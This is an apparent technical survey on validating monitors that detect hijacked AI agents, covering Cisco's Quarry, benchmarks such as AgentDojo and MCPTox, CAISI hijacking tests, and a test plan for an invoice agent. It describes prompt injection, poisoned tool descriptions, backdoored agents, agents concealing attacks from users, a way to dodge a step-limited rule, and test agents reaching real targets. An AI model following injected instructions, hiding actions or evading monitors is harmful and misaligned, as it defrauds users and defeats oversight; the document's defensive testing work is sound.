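Cisco released Project Quarry in October 2026 as a free, open-source tool. In *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks*, Townsend (2026) calls it a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a sequence of harmless-looking actions. It is modelled on Snort and YARA, older tools that let security staff share rules for recognising hostile network traffic and malicious files.

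An agent may have good reasons to read a configuration file or contact an outside server. A typical rule for detecting stolen passwords raises an alarm if the agent reads a file of secrets and then makes an outside request within four steps, according to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*. Quarry turns each rule into a finite-state automaton, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. Reading the secrets puts this automaton on alert, and an outside request within the four-step limit triggers the alarm.

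The four-step limit shows a weakness of fixed rules. An attacker who knew about it could have the agent take four harmless steps before sending the data. A longer limit would make this harder, but it would also flag more legitimate sessions, such as when a coding agent reads its settings and later downloads a software package.

Rules can also use classifiers and language models to assess whether an instruction is suspicious, while exact checks handle commands, matching text and the order of actions (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру*). When a rule fires, Quarry returns the actions and text that triggered it so staff can check the result. Quarry does not block anything itself, but other security software can use its output to stop or quarantine an action.

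For the altered invoice, a company could combine a classifier that recognises requests to change bank details with a check for a payment later in the same session. The rule would work even if the attacker used new wording, as long as the classifier still recognised the request. It would also fire whenever a supplier really did change banks. Somebody would have to anticipate this type of fraud, because Quarry does not learn what the agent normally does.

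Antipov reports no detection or false alarm rate for Quarry, although Cisco already uses it in its AI Defense product. Cisco used a published timeline to work out where Quarry might have detected a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but has not run the tool on the actual logs. This is weak evidence, because it is much easier to write a rule for an attack after reading how it unfolded.

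Other developers have published such figures. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector for companies' agents that uses company policies, the source code of the agents' tools and information about known threats. On its own benchmark, ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms. On a separate set of 38 prompt injections, it caught all of them and raised three false alarms, while a competing tool, LlamaFirewall, caught 37 and raised 21 false alarms.

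The results also vary by type of attack. ADR caught all five attempts to bypass security controls, but only one of five cases of permission abuse. A single overall rate would not show this difference. The altered invoice has features of both prompt injection, which ADR detected very well, and permission abuse, so an operator would have to test ADR on the invoice attack itself.

### Which detectors are anomaly detection

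The table shows which of the six systems are anomaly detection in the strict sense.

| System | How it reaches a verdict | Strict anomaly detection? | Language model call |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Comparison with past normal sessions | Yes | For the semantic check |
| TrajAD | Training on sessions with injected faults | No | At every check |
| SentinelAgent | A model's judgement, guided by policies | No | At detection |
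| MindGuard | Supervised analysis of attention weights | No | None, but needs the agent model's weights |
| Google's Agent Anomaly Detection | Statistical filter, then a model's judgement | Only the statistical filter | For flagged sessions |
| Project Quarry | Written rules, some with classifiers | No | If a rule includes one |

The drift detector in MI9 would also qualify, because it compares an agent with its own past behaviour. TraceAegis is a less obvious case. Zavrak classifies it as supervised, which is fair in one respect because someone has to make sure that the training sessions are normal, but Liu and colleagues do not train it on attacks. Zavrak also lists it as needing no language model at detection time, but the TraceAegis paper includes the prompt for a model to compare conditions at that stage.

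TraceAegis can flag an attack that nobody has thought of if it changes the sequence of calls or the conditions in the rules, but it can also flag a harmless task because it is new. Quarry ignores new behaviour that matches none of its rules, whether it is harmless or an attack.

A product's name doesn't reliably show which of these it does. The default detectors in Google's Agent Anomaly Detection look for threat patterns from OWASP's list of risks to agents, such as tool misuse and privilege abuse, so many of the anomalies it reports may be matches with known types of threat. An operator who must meet the draft OWASP requirement to detect deviations in an agent's behaviour should therefore check whether the product learns a baseline for that agent, and whether the baseline includes the values an attacker would change.

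## Validating a control before deployment

Validation means testing whether a control does its job, which takes more than checking that it is switched on. Suppose the invoice agent's owner finds a detector whose baseline includes each supplier's account numbers. It might catch the altered invoice, but the owner also needs to know how often it would catch such changes and how many legitimate payments it would delay.

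### Installed, working and effective

An operator needs different evidence to show that a control is installed, that it works as specified, and that it reduces successful attacks.

To show that a monitor is installed, the operator needs its configuration and a sample of its records. The records matter because a monitor can run for months without receiving the data it needs. Zhang and colleagues list what to log for each route of attack. For a tool's output, the list includes field names, data types, text lengths and the output's position in the prompt, which matters because a model is more likely to follow instructions near the end. For retrieved documents, it includes the source and a hash, a short code that changes if someone edits the text. The invoice agent's owner could compare this list with last week's logs, and would also check the logs for the account number.

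To show that the monitor works as specified, a tester gives it sessions in which they already know whether it should raise an alarm. If the specification calls for an alarm whenever a supplier's account changes, the tester can change an account and check whether the monitor raises one. Repeating this with many attacked and benign sessions gives the monitor's recall and false positive rate. A monitor could do well on both and still save no money, for example if its alarms arrive an hour after the payments.

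Showing that a monitor reduces successful attacks requires attacking the whole system and measuring success independently of the monitor's alarms. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) measures success this way when testing a monitor called Argus. The paper checks separately for each attack's effects, and counts an attack that has done its damage as successful even if Argus detects it afterwards.

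However, the paper's defence success rate counts every attack that fails, including those the agent ignored without help. Suppose 90 of 100 attacks fail with a monitor running. If 70 would have failed anyway, the monitor cut the number of successful attacks from 30 to 10. If 89 would have failed anyway, it stopped only one. The defence success rate is 90% in both cases, so the tester also has to run the attacks with the monitor off.

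Automated compliance checks confirm that a control is installed, and a SOC 2 Type II audit or an AISVS assessment may also check that it works as specified. None of these normally involves attacking the agent, so an operator who wants to know whether attacks would succeed usually has to arrange a separate test.

### How public test suites build attacks

Operators can borrow from several published suites of attacks on agents. A common starting point is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks in total. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, so the office's 40 tasks and six goals make 240 cases. The four environments together have 629. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the data to send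 them as much money as possible.

After each run, a program checks the state of the simulated environment to see whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an instruction that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. They report how many tasks the agent completes with and without attacks, and how often the attacker succeeds.

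None of these measures is recall, because an attack can also fail when the agent ignores it or is too weak to carry it out. A detector that halted every session would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but the agent would complete no tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they added a ProtectAI detector to an agent. It stopped many attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks.

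The most useful AgentDojo cases for the invoice agent's owner are the 17% in which the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. The altered invoice attack works the same way, because the agent needs the payment tool to do its job. In the other cases, a simple restriction on tools might stop the attack, so a good overall score could be weak evidence that a control prevents invoice fraud.

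*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that AgentDojo also makes some defences look more practical than they are. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, and its data contains few harmless instructions. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan or by treating every outside instruction as hostile. The AgentDyn suite has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases, and every task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a shopping site might tell the agent to log in before paying.

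Almost all of the ten defences tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. With detectors from ProtectAI and PIGuard, the agent completed almost no tasks, because the detectors could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Suppliers' emails contain many harmless instructions, such as a request to quote the invoice number, so the owner's benign test sessions need to include such instructions.

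*MCPTox* tests poisoned tools instead of poisoned data. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) collected 353 tools from 45 working MCP servers, wrote 1,348 attacks from three templates with help from language models, and checked the attacks by hand. Each attack adds a malicious tool whose description tells the agent to misuse one of the legitimate tools. The malicious tool never runs, so a monitor that looks only for calls to unfamiliar tools would miss the attack.

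One of MCPTox's templates has the agent change a value in a call it was already going to make, such as the recipient of an email. This closely resembles the altered invoice. Across 20 model configurations, all now old, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average, and every model refused less than 3%. MCPTox does not measure whether a monitor would have raised an alarm.

Other tests include a defence. *MCPSecBench* (2025) runs ready-made malicious servers against two existing protection systems. *StepGuard* (2026) puts a guard model in front of each tool call in AgentDojo and measures both attack success and completed tasks. Measuring both is the right way to find out whether a control reduces attacks without stopping too much work, but separate counts of missed attacks and false alarms would make it easier to see why a control failed.

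### Government hijacking tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, used AgentDojo to test how easily attackers could hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). It added attacks meant to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, copy user data in bulk or send personalised phishing emails.

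A model that resisted the attacks already in AgentDojo was still easy to hijack with new ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using only some of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments.

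CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes HijackEval, a newer private test set in a simulated office with synthetic emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of four attacker goals and three places to plant an instruction, CAISI picks whichever of 31 public attacks works best on one set of scenarios and measures its success on another. CAISI also uses software to search for attacks tailored to each model. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But GLM-5.2 withstood fewer rounds of the tailored attacks than the closed American models did, a difference that public attacks alone would not have revealed.

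Competitions are another way to get new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and at least once against every model. In each of the 41 scenarios, the harmful action was related to the agent's legitimate task, which is why the altered invoice is difficult to detect. Most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to hide the attack from the user. The participants could see the conversation and knew which harmful action to aim for, so the success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt are not estimates of how often real attackers succeed.

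The organisers keep the competition current with new rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios that include unintended payments. But most of the successful attacks are private. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen, but none of them worked on any closed model, so an owner whose agent uses a closed model would learn almost nothing by running them. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. Testers should therefore prefer attacks that have succeeded against robust models.

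CAISI's tests and the competition measure attack success. An operator can use them to choose a model or to get attacks for a test, but they don't measure a monitor's recall.

### Test sets for detectors

A tester needs labelled traces to measure recall. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) note that AgentDojo, AgentDyn and similar suites produce success rates instead. Their paper, *AgentDrift*, provides 12,536 synthetic traces with a label on every step: 5,536 contain successful attacks, 1,500 contain attacks that the agent resisted, 1,500 are harmless but resemble attacks, and 4,000 are ordinary sessions.

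In a test of how well a detector finds compromises, an alarm about a resisted attack counts as a false positive because no compromise occurred. The operator may still want to know about the attempt. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend reporting false positive rates separately for ordinary sessions, lookalikes and resisted attacks, because a detector can fail on each for a different reason.

Labels can also be wrong. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model to check theirs, but it misjudged the harmless lookalikes, so they also audited 1,200 traces by hand. *DriftNet* (2026) reports a detector that missed 12 attacks in a test of 1,722 traces. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the attack's entry point contained no readable instruction. Some of these misses may be due more to the test data than to the detector, so a tester should read the trace of every missed attack before drawing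 conclusions.

A detector's score also depends on how the tester counts unusable answers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tests detectors on attacked web pages and harmless control pages, leaves most failed, refused and malformed responses out of its calculations. In live use, the software has to either stop the session or let it continue after such a response, so the tester should count each one according to what the software would do.

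An operator can also build a labelled test from an existing attack suite. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) used AgentDojo to build one for 15 classifiers that scan tool outputs for injected instructions. AgentDojo includes the correct tool calls for each task, so Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs that were harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as attacked if it had changed.

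Recall varied widely between benchmarks. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in an older benchmark called BIPIA, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. A buyer who saw only the BIPIA result might overestimate how well PIGuard detects attacks on agents.

Liu also measured how many tasks the false alarms would block. ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. An average task produces 3.5 outputs, and one flagged output stops the task, so the detector would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. That is close to the 71% expected if the errors were independent (1 − 0.699^3.5). For the invoice agent, which makes three calls per session, a false positive rate of 1% per output could block almost 3% of sessions.

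### A procedure for validation

Published results can help an operator choose which detectors to test, but they are a poor substitute for testing on the operator's own agent. Hossain and colleagues rated the quality of the 85 papers they reviewed, and real-world applicability had the lowest average score, 2.9 out of 5. They also warn that researchers are more likely to publish favourable results, so the literature may overstate how well detection works.

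The operator should write down a threat model and a pass mark before testing the monitor. The threat model describes what the attacker wants and which emails, web pages or tools the attacker controls. The pass mark is the set of results that would justify using the monitor, and it should be set in advance because almost any monitor can pass if the operator chooses the mark after seeing the results.

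The benign sessions should come from the agent's own work, because false alarm rates on other text can be misleading. ProtectAI's detector flagged 1.2% of the business emails in Liu's test but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. The sample should also include rare but legitimate events. If the company's 40 suppliers each change banks once every five years, there will be eight changes a year among about 10,000 payments. A detector could flag all eight and add only 0.08 percentage points to its false positive rate. A month of ordinary sessions would probably contain no bank changes, so the owner has to look for past examples in the company's records.

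The attacks should run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system from which nothing can reach real people or accounts. In a badly isolated test, an invoice agent that pays an attacker's account would lose real money. NSFOCUS's *AISI Reveals AI Agents Autonomously Attacking Real People and Systems* describes a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents reached real targets. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of an alert about data leaving a test system, then reviewed 122 test runs containing more than 212,000 messages.

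The operator should keep some tasks and types of attack entirely out of development. A random split of the sessions can put near-copies of an attack in both the development data and the final test, which inflates the score. CAISI avoided this by testing its new attacks on tasks it had not used to write them. The operator should also ask the vendor whether the detector was trained on the test data. Liu could check this thoroughly for only two of the 15 detectors, because the other developers had not published enough about their data.

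The operator then chooses the alarm threshold using separate data and freezes it before the final test. Liu chose each threshold for the 1% comparison using the same benign outputs that measured performance, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. In a real deployment, the operator must choose the threshold before seeing the sessions it will apply to.

If the monitor passes, the next stage is a silent trial. The monitor receives live sessions and records its verdicts, but it blocks nothing and sends no alarms to the staff on duty. A reviewer checks the verdicts later. The trial shows how often the monitor would interrupt real work and whether it receives complete data at busy times. It provides little evidence about recall, because few live sessions, if any, will contain attacks. Existing protections, such as payment approvals, should stay on throughout.

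The operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, the tools or the prompt. A new model can make the baseline obsolete and may be vulnerable to different attacks, and a new tool adds a description that an attacker might poison. Repeating the old attacks is quick and catches known weaknesses, but the operator also needs new attacks, as CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* offers a ready-to-run version of the suite, which makes it easier to repeat the old attacks.

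### How many sessions a test needs

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some later. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent benign sessions without a false alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small medical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction. For more than about 30 sessions, the bound is close to 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/*n* rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

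The table applies the bound to the invoice agent, assuming 40 sessions per working day.

| Benign sessions without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false positive rate | Working days needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 14% | 0.5 |
| 59 | 5% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 7.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 750 |

Busy agents may need false-alarm rates as low as 0.01% to keep alarms manageable. To show such a rate, the invoice agent's owner would need about three years of sessions without a single false alarm, and the company would almost certainly change the model in that time. One false alarm raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so the owner would need about 47,000 sessions. A vendor that has tested only 2,000 sessions can't support a claim of a rate below 0.01%, because even a test with no false alarms would only show a rate below 0.15%.

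The same formula applies to missed attacks. If a monitor catches all of 20 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. It would have to catch all of 59 attacks to show a miss rate below 5%. Carter and Woolson repeat an earlier statistician's warning that a diagnostic test that misses no cases in a small sample can create unreasonable optimism.

Larger tests also leave some uncertainty. *DriftNet*'s detector caught 95.5% of the attacks on banking agents and missed five, which implies about 111 attacks. The 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 9%, twice the measured 4.5%.

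The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which repeats of the same attack are not. CAISI tried five attack tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate over 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. It was lower because success varied greatly between tasks. Repeats do show how a persistent attacker might fare, but 25 repeats of one attack provide much less evidence about recall than 25 different attacks. Similarly, replaying 300 benign emails 100 times is not equivalent to testing 30,000 independent sessions.

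The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Attackers who know how a monitor works can lower its detection rate, so results from a fixed set of attacks overstate the protection it provides.

### A test plan for the invoice agent

This plan is for a detector that compares each pending payment with the supplier's past payments and holds it if the difference is too large. The numbers are for a company that can tolerate about two false alarms a week.

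| Part of the test | Plan |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider wants the company to pay the wrong account or pay money it does not owe. The outsider can send emails, publish web pages and write one tool's description, but cannot edit supplier records, purchase orders or the detector. |
| Pass marks | At most one of 100 attacks results in a payment. The silent trial produces at most three false alarms in 800 sessions. The agent's owner signs these limits before testing begins. |
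| Benign sessions | Use six months of real sessions. Add every honest change of bank details on record, first payments to new suppliers, and emails with harmless instructions. |
| Attacks | Write 20 attacks of each of five types: a new account in an email, a new account in a note from the search agent, a poisoned tool description, a duplicate invoice and an inflated amount. |
| Sandbox | Copy the agent, with its current model and prompt, and connect it to a fake mailbox and a fake bank. Allow no outside connection except to the model. Use the fake bank's ledger to decide whether an attack succeeded. |
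| Held-out data | Give the developers separate practice attacks of the first three types, on 20 of the 40 suppliers. Use the other 20 suppliers and all five types in the final test. |
| Threshold | Choose it using only the first 20 suppliers, then freeze it. |
| Final attack test | Run all 100 attacks with the detector off, then with it on. If fewer than 20 succeed with it off, write stronger attacks and start again. |
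| Silent trial | Run the detector beside live work for 20 working days. Have an accountant check every alarm and 50 randomly chosen sessions without one. Each week, send a small payment to an unfamiliar account that the company owns, to confirm that the detector still works. |
| Repeat tests | After any change of model, tool or prompt, replay the benign sessions and run old and new attacks. Repeat the silent trial if the false alarms have changed. |

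If one of the 100 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 4.7%. Three false alarms in 800 sessions, excluding the weekly test payments, give an upper bound of 0.97% on the false-alarm rate, or about two a week. Both bounds are approximate, because attacks of the same type resemble one another and so do sessions with the same supplier.

The owner should also examine each type of attack separately. If twenty attacks of one type all fail, the owner can conclude only that the success rate for that type is probably below 14%. If the detector stops every altered account but misses duplicate invoices, the company could use it for altered accounts and add a rule that rejects repeated invoice numbers.

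A simple rule that holds the first payment to any account would be worth testing the same way. A more expensive detector would be justified only if it stopped more attacks or interrupted fewer legitimate payments than that rule.

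## What controlled tests show

The case for anomaly detection also assumes that a compromise changes something the monitor records. In May 2026, Zavrak tested this by giving classifiers different parts of the record and measuring how well they separated attacked sessions from benign ones. Other researchers have tried similar detectors on new models, tools and benchmarks, often with much worse results.

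### Tool names compared with full content

Zavrak's main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark in which agents carry out 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It provided 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacks changed the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response or both.

Zavrak described each session in two ways. The metadata description gave each tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. For the content description, a sentence encoder converted each argument and response into 384 numbers representing its meaning. Zavrak then trained classifiers on labelled sessions from 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training and kept 20% for the final test. No task appeared in more than one group.

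A graph neural network, which treats tool calls as connected points and passes information between them, reached an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with content. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, reached 0.975 with content. It detected 92.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.1% of the benign sessions.

The premise therefore seems to hold for most of these attacks, provided the monitor records content. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out arguments and results by default, so an operator who never changes the settings is closer to the 0.640 case. Hashing the arguments doesn't solve the problem, because the hash of the invoice agent's payment call changes with the amount as well as the account, so most legitimate payments would have a new hash too.

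The connections between calls added little. A neural network that ignored them reached 0.896, so most of the useful information was in the text. This result counts against detectors that rely mainly on how often and in what order an agent uses its tools, such as MI9's drift detector.

### How shared tasks inflate a score

Zavrak also split the sessions at random, so the same task could appear in both the training and test data. On this split, and with a slightly different graph network, the metadata score rose from 0.640 to 0.898 and the content score from 0.891 to 0.992.

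The network had not become better at detecting attacks. Different tasks in RAS-Eval use different tools, so the network can use tool names to help identify the task and learn how often that task's sessions carry an attack label. Suppose one task has 10 benign and 10 attacked sessions, and another has 5 benign and 95 attacked. A classifier that only recognises the task could score every session of the first at 0.5 and every session of the second at 0.95. Its AUROC across these sessions would be 0.79, although it had not used any sign of an attack and would do no better than chance on a new task.

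The invoice agent's owner should not expect 0.898 from metadata either. A test on familiar tasks is arguably fairer for an agent that does the same task every day, but when there is only one task, every session has the same tool names, so they no longer work as a shortcut.

### When an attack changes only the arguments

Zavrak broke down the results of one run of the graph network, using content, by what the attack had changed.

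| What the attack changed | Sessions in the test | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

The altered invoice is most like the attacks in the last row, because it changes one argument of the payment call. Zavrak explains that replacing a single value, such as a file path, may change the text's encoding no more than ordinary variation does. A sentence encoder is probably a poor tool for detecting this attack, because it represents meaning and two account numbers mean much the same thing.

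The 36.8% recall is a rough estimate based on 21 of 57 sessions detected, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%. XGBoost might have done better, but Zavrak gives no such breakdown for it. The invoice attack also leaves a second clue, because the trace includes the fraudulent email as the email tool's response. How much that helps would depend on whether the email reads differently from a supplier's honest one.

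This weakness is hard to see in the overall recall because about 82% of the attacks in RAS-Eval changed both arguments and responses. The last row is most relevant to an operator who is mainly worried about altered payments.

### One attacked model and eight benign ones

All the attacked sessions came from agents running on GLM-4-Flash, while the benign sessions came from eight models. A classifier could therefore have scored well partly by recognising how GLM-4-Flash writes. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify the model (AUROC 0.41), but the content still might. There were too few benign GLM-4-Flash sessions to repeat the test on that model alone.

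Zavrak's classifiers also score a session only after it has ended, when the invoice agent has already paid. They learned from labelled attacks, so the study bears only indirectly on anomaly detection. It suggests that the record contains enough information to separate most attacked sessions from benign ones, but it does not show whether a detector could do this without examples of attacks.

Zavrak came closest to testing a detector that flags sessions simply for being far from normal. Zavrak first trained a network on benign sessions alone, by having it match altered copies of the same session, and then trained it on labelled sessions, as with the other networks. With 10% of the labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.686 on RAS-Eval, compared with 0.800 for a network that skipped the first stage. With all the labels, the two scored about the same, at 0.939 and 0.944. Learning from normal sessions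 first brought no reliable gain, but this doesn't rule out a detector that relies only on distance from normal, because Zavrak did not test one.

### ATBench's paired sessions

The second dataset, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), was much harder. It contains 1,000 simulated sessions, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, and reviewers checked every one. The researchers built safe and unsafe versions from the same scenario. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. In some sessions, a danger planted early takes effect only several turns later.

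On this data, the four classical models that Zavrak tried, including XGBoost, had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.78. XGBoost caught 64.3% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 27.4% of the safe ones. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to short sessions, typically two or three tool calls, and to subtler attacks. The pairing may also have contributed, since a classifier can't use the topic or tools to tell the safe and unsafe versions apart if they share both.

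ATBench was also difficult for language models without special training. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe sessions, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught 71.0% of the unsafe sessions and flagged about 18% of the safe ones. Newer models may do better. Even with the whole session to read, GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in only a third of the unsafe sessions.

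### Harm that the trace leaves out

Some compromises may not appear in even a long trace. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a rebuilt version of RAS-Eval that addresses this problem and contains 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks.

In one example, an agent editing a document runs a script called audit.py. Besides doing its intended job, the script creates an unauthorised directory, which a later step deletes. The log records only that the agent ran the script, and the final state of the machine is clean. An evaluator who relied on the log and the final state would call the session secure.

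The opposite error is also possible. A malicious script that tries to download a program does no harm if the machine lacks the download tool it needs, so a log entry for the script doesn't prove that the attack succeeded. Fu and colleagues therefore write rules about what must and must not happen. After each event, they check the tool calls, the relevant files and other parts of the system against those rules. These checks would reveal the directory in the example as soon as it appeared.

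The same thing could happen to the invoice agent if an attacker took over its payment tool. The agent would submit the right account number, and the tool would report success while sending the money elsewhere. The trace would be identical to that of a legitimate payment, so no detector that used only the trace could tell them apart. To detect the theft, the company would need the bank's record of the payment.

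### A classifier with too few benign examples

A classifier can also fail when the evidence is in the trace. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model to label OpenTelemetry traces as benign, suspicious or malicious, aiming to catch attacks whose individual steps look harmless. The training data included 35,026 synthetic traces, but the test used only 30.

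The model labelled 9 of the 15 attacks and 10 of the 15 benign traces malicious. The benign count gives the 66.7% false positive rate that Zavrak cites, though with so few traces the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The model labelled all the other traces suspicious. If an operator treated that label as an alarm too, recall and the false positive rate would both be 100%.

Del Rosario blames the training data, an estimated 90% of which concerned attacks. The model had seen so few ordinary workflows that it treated almost any sequence of steps as a threat. When an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, the model called it data theft. When another checked disk usage and logged the result, the model called it an attempt to exhaust resources. Yet when an agent read a password file and sent data to attacker.com, the model labelled the trace only suspicious.

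Del Rosario then told the model that most business workflows are harmless and gave it examples, but the results did not change. The model also correctly answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions, so a vendor's claim that its model understands attacks is weak evidence that the model classifies traces well.

Anomaly detection has an advantage here because it doesn't need labelled examples of every harmless thing an agent might do. If an agent emails a report every morning, that workflow is part of its baseline.

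### Detectors trained only on normal sessions

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, tested anomaly detection in this strict sense, but on malfunctions instead of attacks. A silent failure, such as an agent repeating itself or picking the wrong tool, produces no clear error signal. The researchers collected sessions from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant, varying the requests, instructions and models.

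Their best detector of this kind was SVDD (support vector data description), which learns a boundary around normal sessions and flags whatever falls outside it. It classified 96.5% of the stock-market sessions and 89.6% of the writing sessions correctly. XGBoost, trained on labelled failures, reached 98.0% and 94.8%. Based on the published precision and recall, SVDD flagged about 3% of normal stock-market sessions, which can be tolerable, but about a quarter of normal writing sessions, which can be very disruptive.

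Pathak and colleagues labelled the sessions in a way that made some of the failures easy to find. They counted a session as anomalous if any agent or tool ran more than once, if an error occurred, or if the agent left the path that an expert had specified. The numbers of tools and steps were among the most useful features, as expected, since repetition is part of the definition. Under these criteria, the invoice agent's harmless retry after a timeout counts as an anomaly, while the altered invoice counts as normal.

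The failures that both SVDD and XGBoost missed were typically short sessions in which the agent took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes omissions as similarly hard to detect, because they barely change the structure of a run and the rest looks like ordinary text and tool use.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, applied the strict method to attacks. Their detector, Skynet, works in four steps.

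1. It turns each session into a graph of steps and the dependencies between them.
2. A neural network converts the graph into a point, so that similar sessions lie close together. To learn which differences matter, the network compares normal sessions with slightly damaged copies, in which, for example, a hand-off between agents is missing or a loop runs too long.
3. The software groups the normal sessions into 150 clusters, because agents have many normal ways of working.
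4. A new session's score is the squared distance from its point to the nearest cluster's centre. Skynet raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that about 1% of normal training sessions exceed.

Replacing the clusters with a single model of normal behaviour reduced recall across three benchmarks from 94.8% to 65.6%.

Skynet caught 82.7% of ATBench's unsafe sessions and flagged five of 562 normal ones (0.89%). It caught 74% of the 77 sessions with an indirect prompt injection, the category closest to the altered invoice. The comparison has a serious flaw. Without it, these would be excellent results for a detector built without examples of attacks.

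The normal sessions came from simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping, while the unsafe ones came from ATBench, which covers more than 2,000 tools. Skynet could therefore have separated the two groups largely by the kind of work involved. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on ATBench's 503 safe sessions, which would have shown whether it did. If Skynet had flagged most of those too, its high recall would mean very little.

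Zavrak did use ATBench's own safe sessions, and even classifiers trained on labelled attacks performed far worse. A detector without those labels is unlikely to be so much better at the same problem, so the choice of normal sessions probably explains much of the difference. Also, 135 of the 497 unsafe sessions contain failures that the agent caused itself, which are not compromises.

### Changing the model behind the agent

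Companies often replace the model behind an agent. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, measured how this affects backdoor detectors, using 1,198 sessions from agents on six models. Half the sessions contained a backdoor, from either malicious examples in the agent's instructions or a compromised tool. The detectors used 51 features, including timing, the order of actions and the size of inputs and outputs.

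A detector was right 92.7% of the time on average when tested on the model that had produced its training data, but only 49.2% of the time on the other five models, which is no better than chance. Timing varied especially widely between models, though some of that may reflect the providers' servers. Training on sessions from all six models, with the model's name as an extra feature, brought accuracy back to 90.6%. To do this before switching models, a company would need labelled sessions from the new model, including attacked ones.

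Sanna included an attack only if at least two features differed from the benign average by more than one standard deviation. This is a reasonable way to confirm that the backdoor had activated, but it leaves out attacks that change very little. The test therefore covers only visible compromises and might have excluded the altered invoice.

### Changing the tools or the benchmark

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026) report the broadest test so far in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They first reviewed eleven evaluations, including those of Zavrak, TraceAegis and Skynet. Six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

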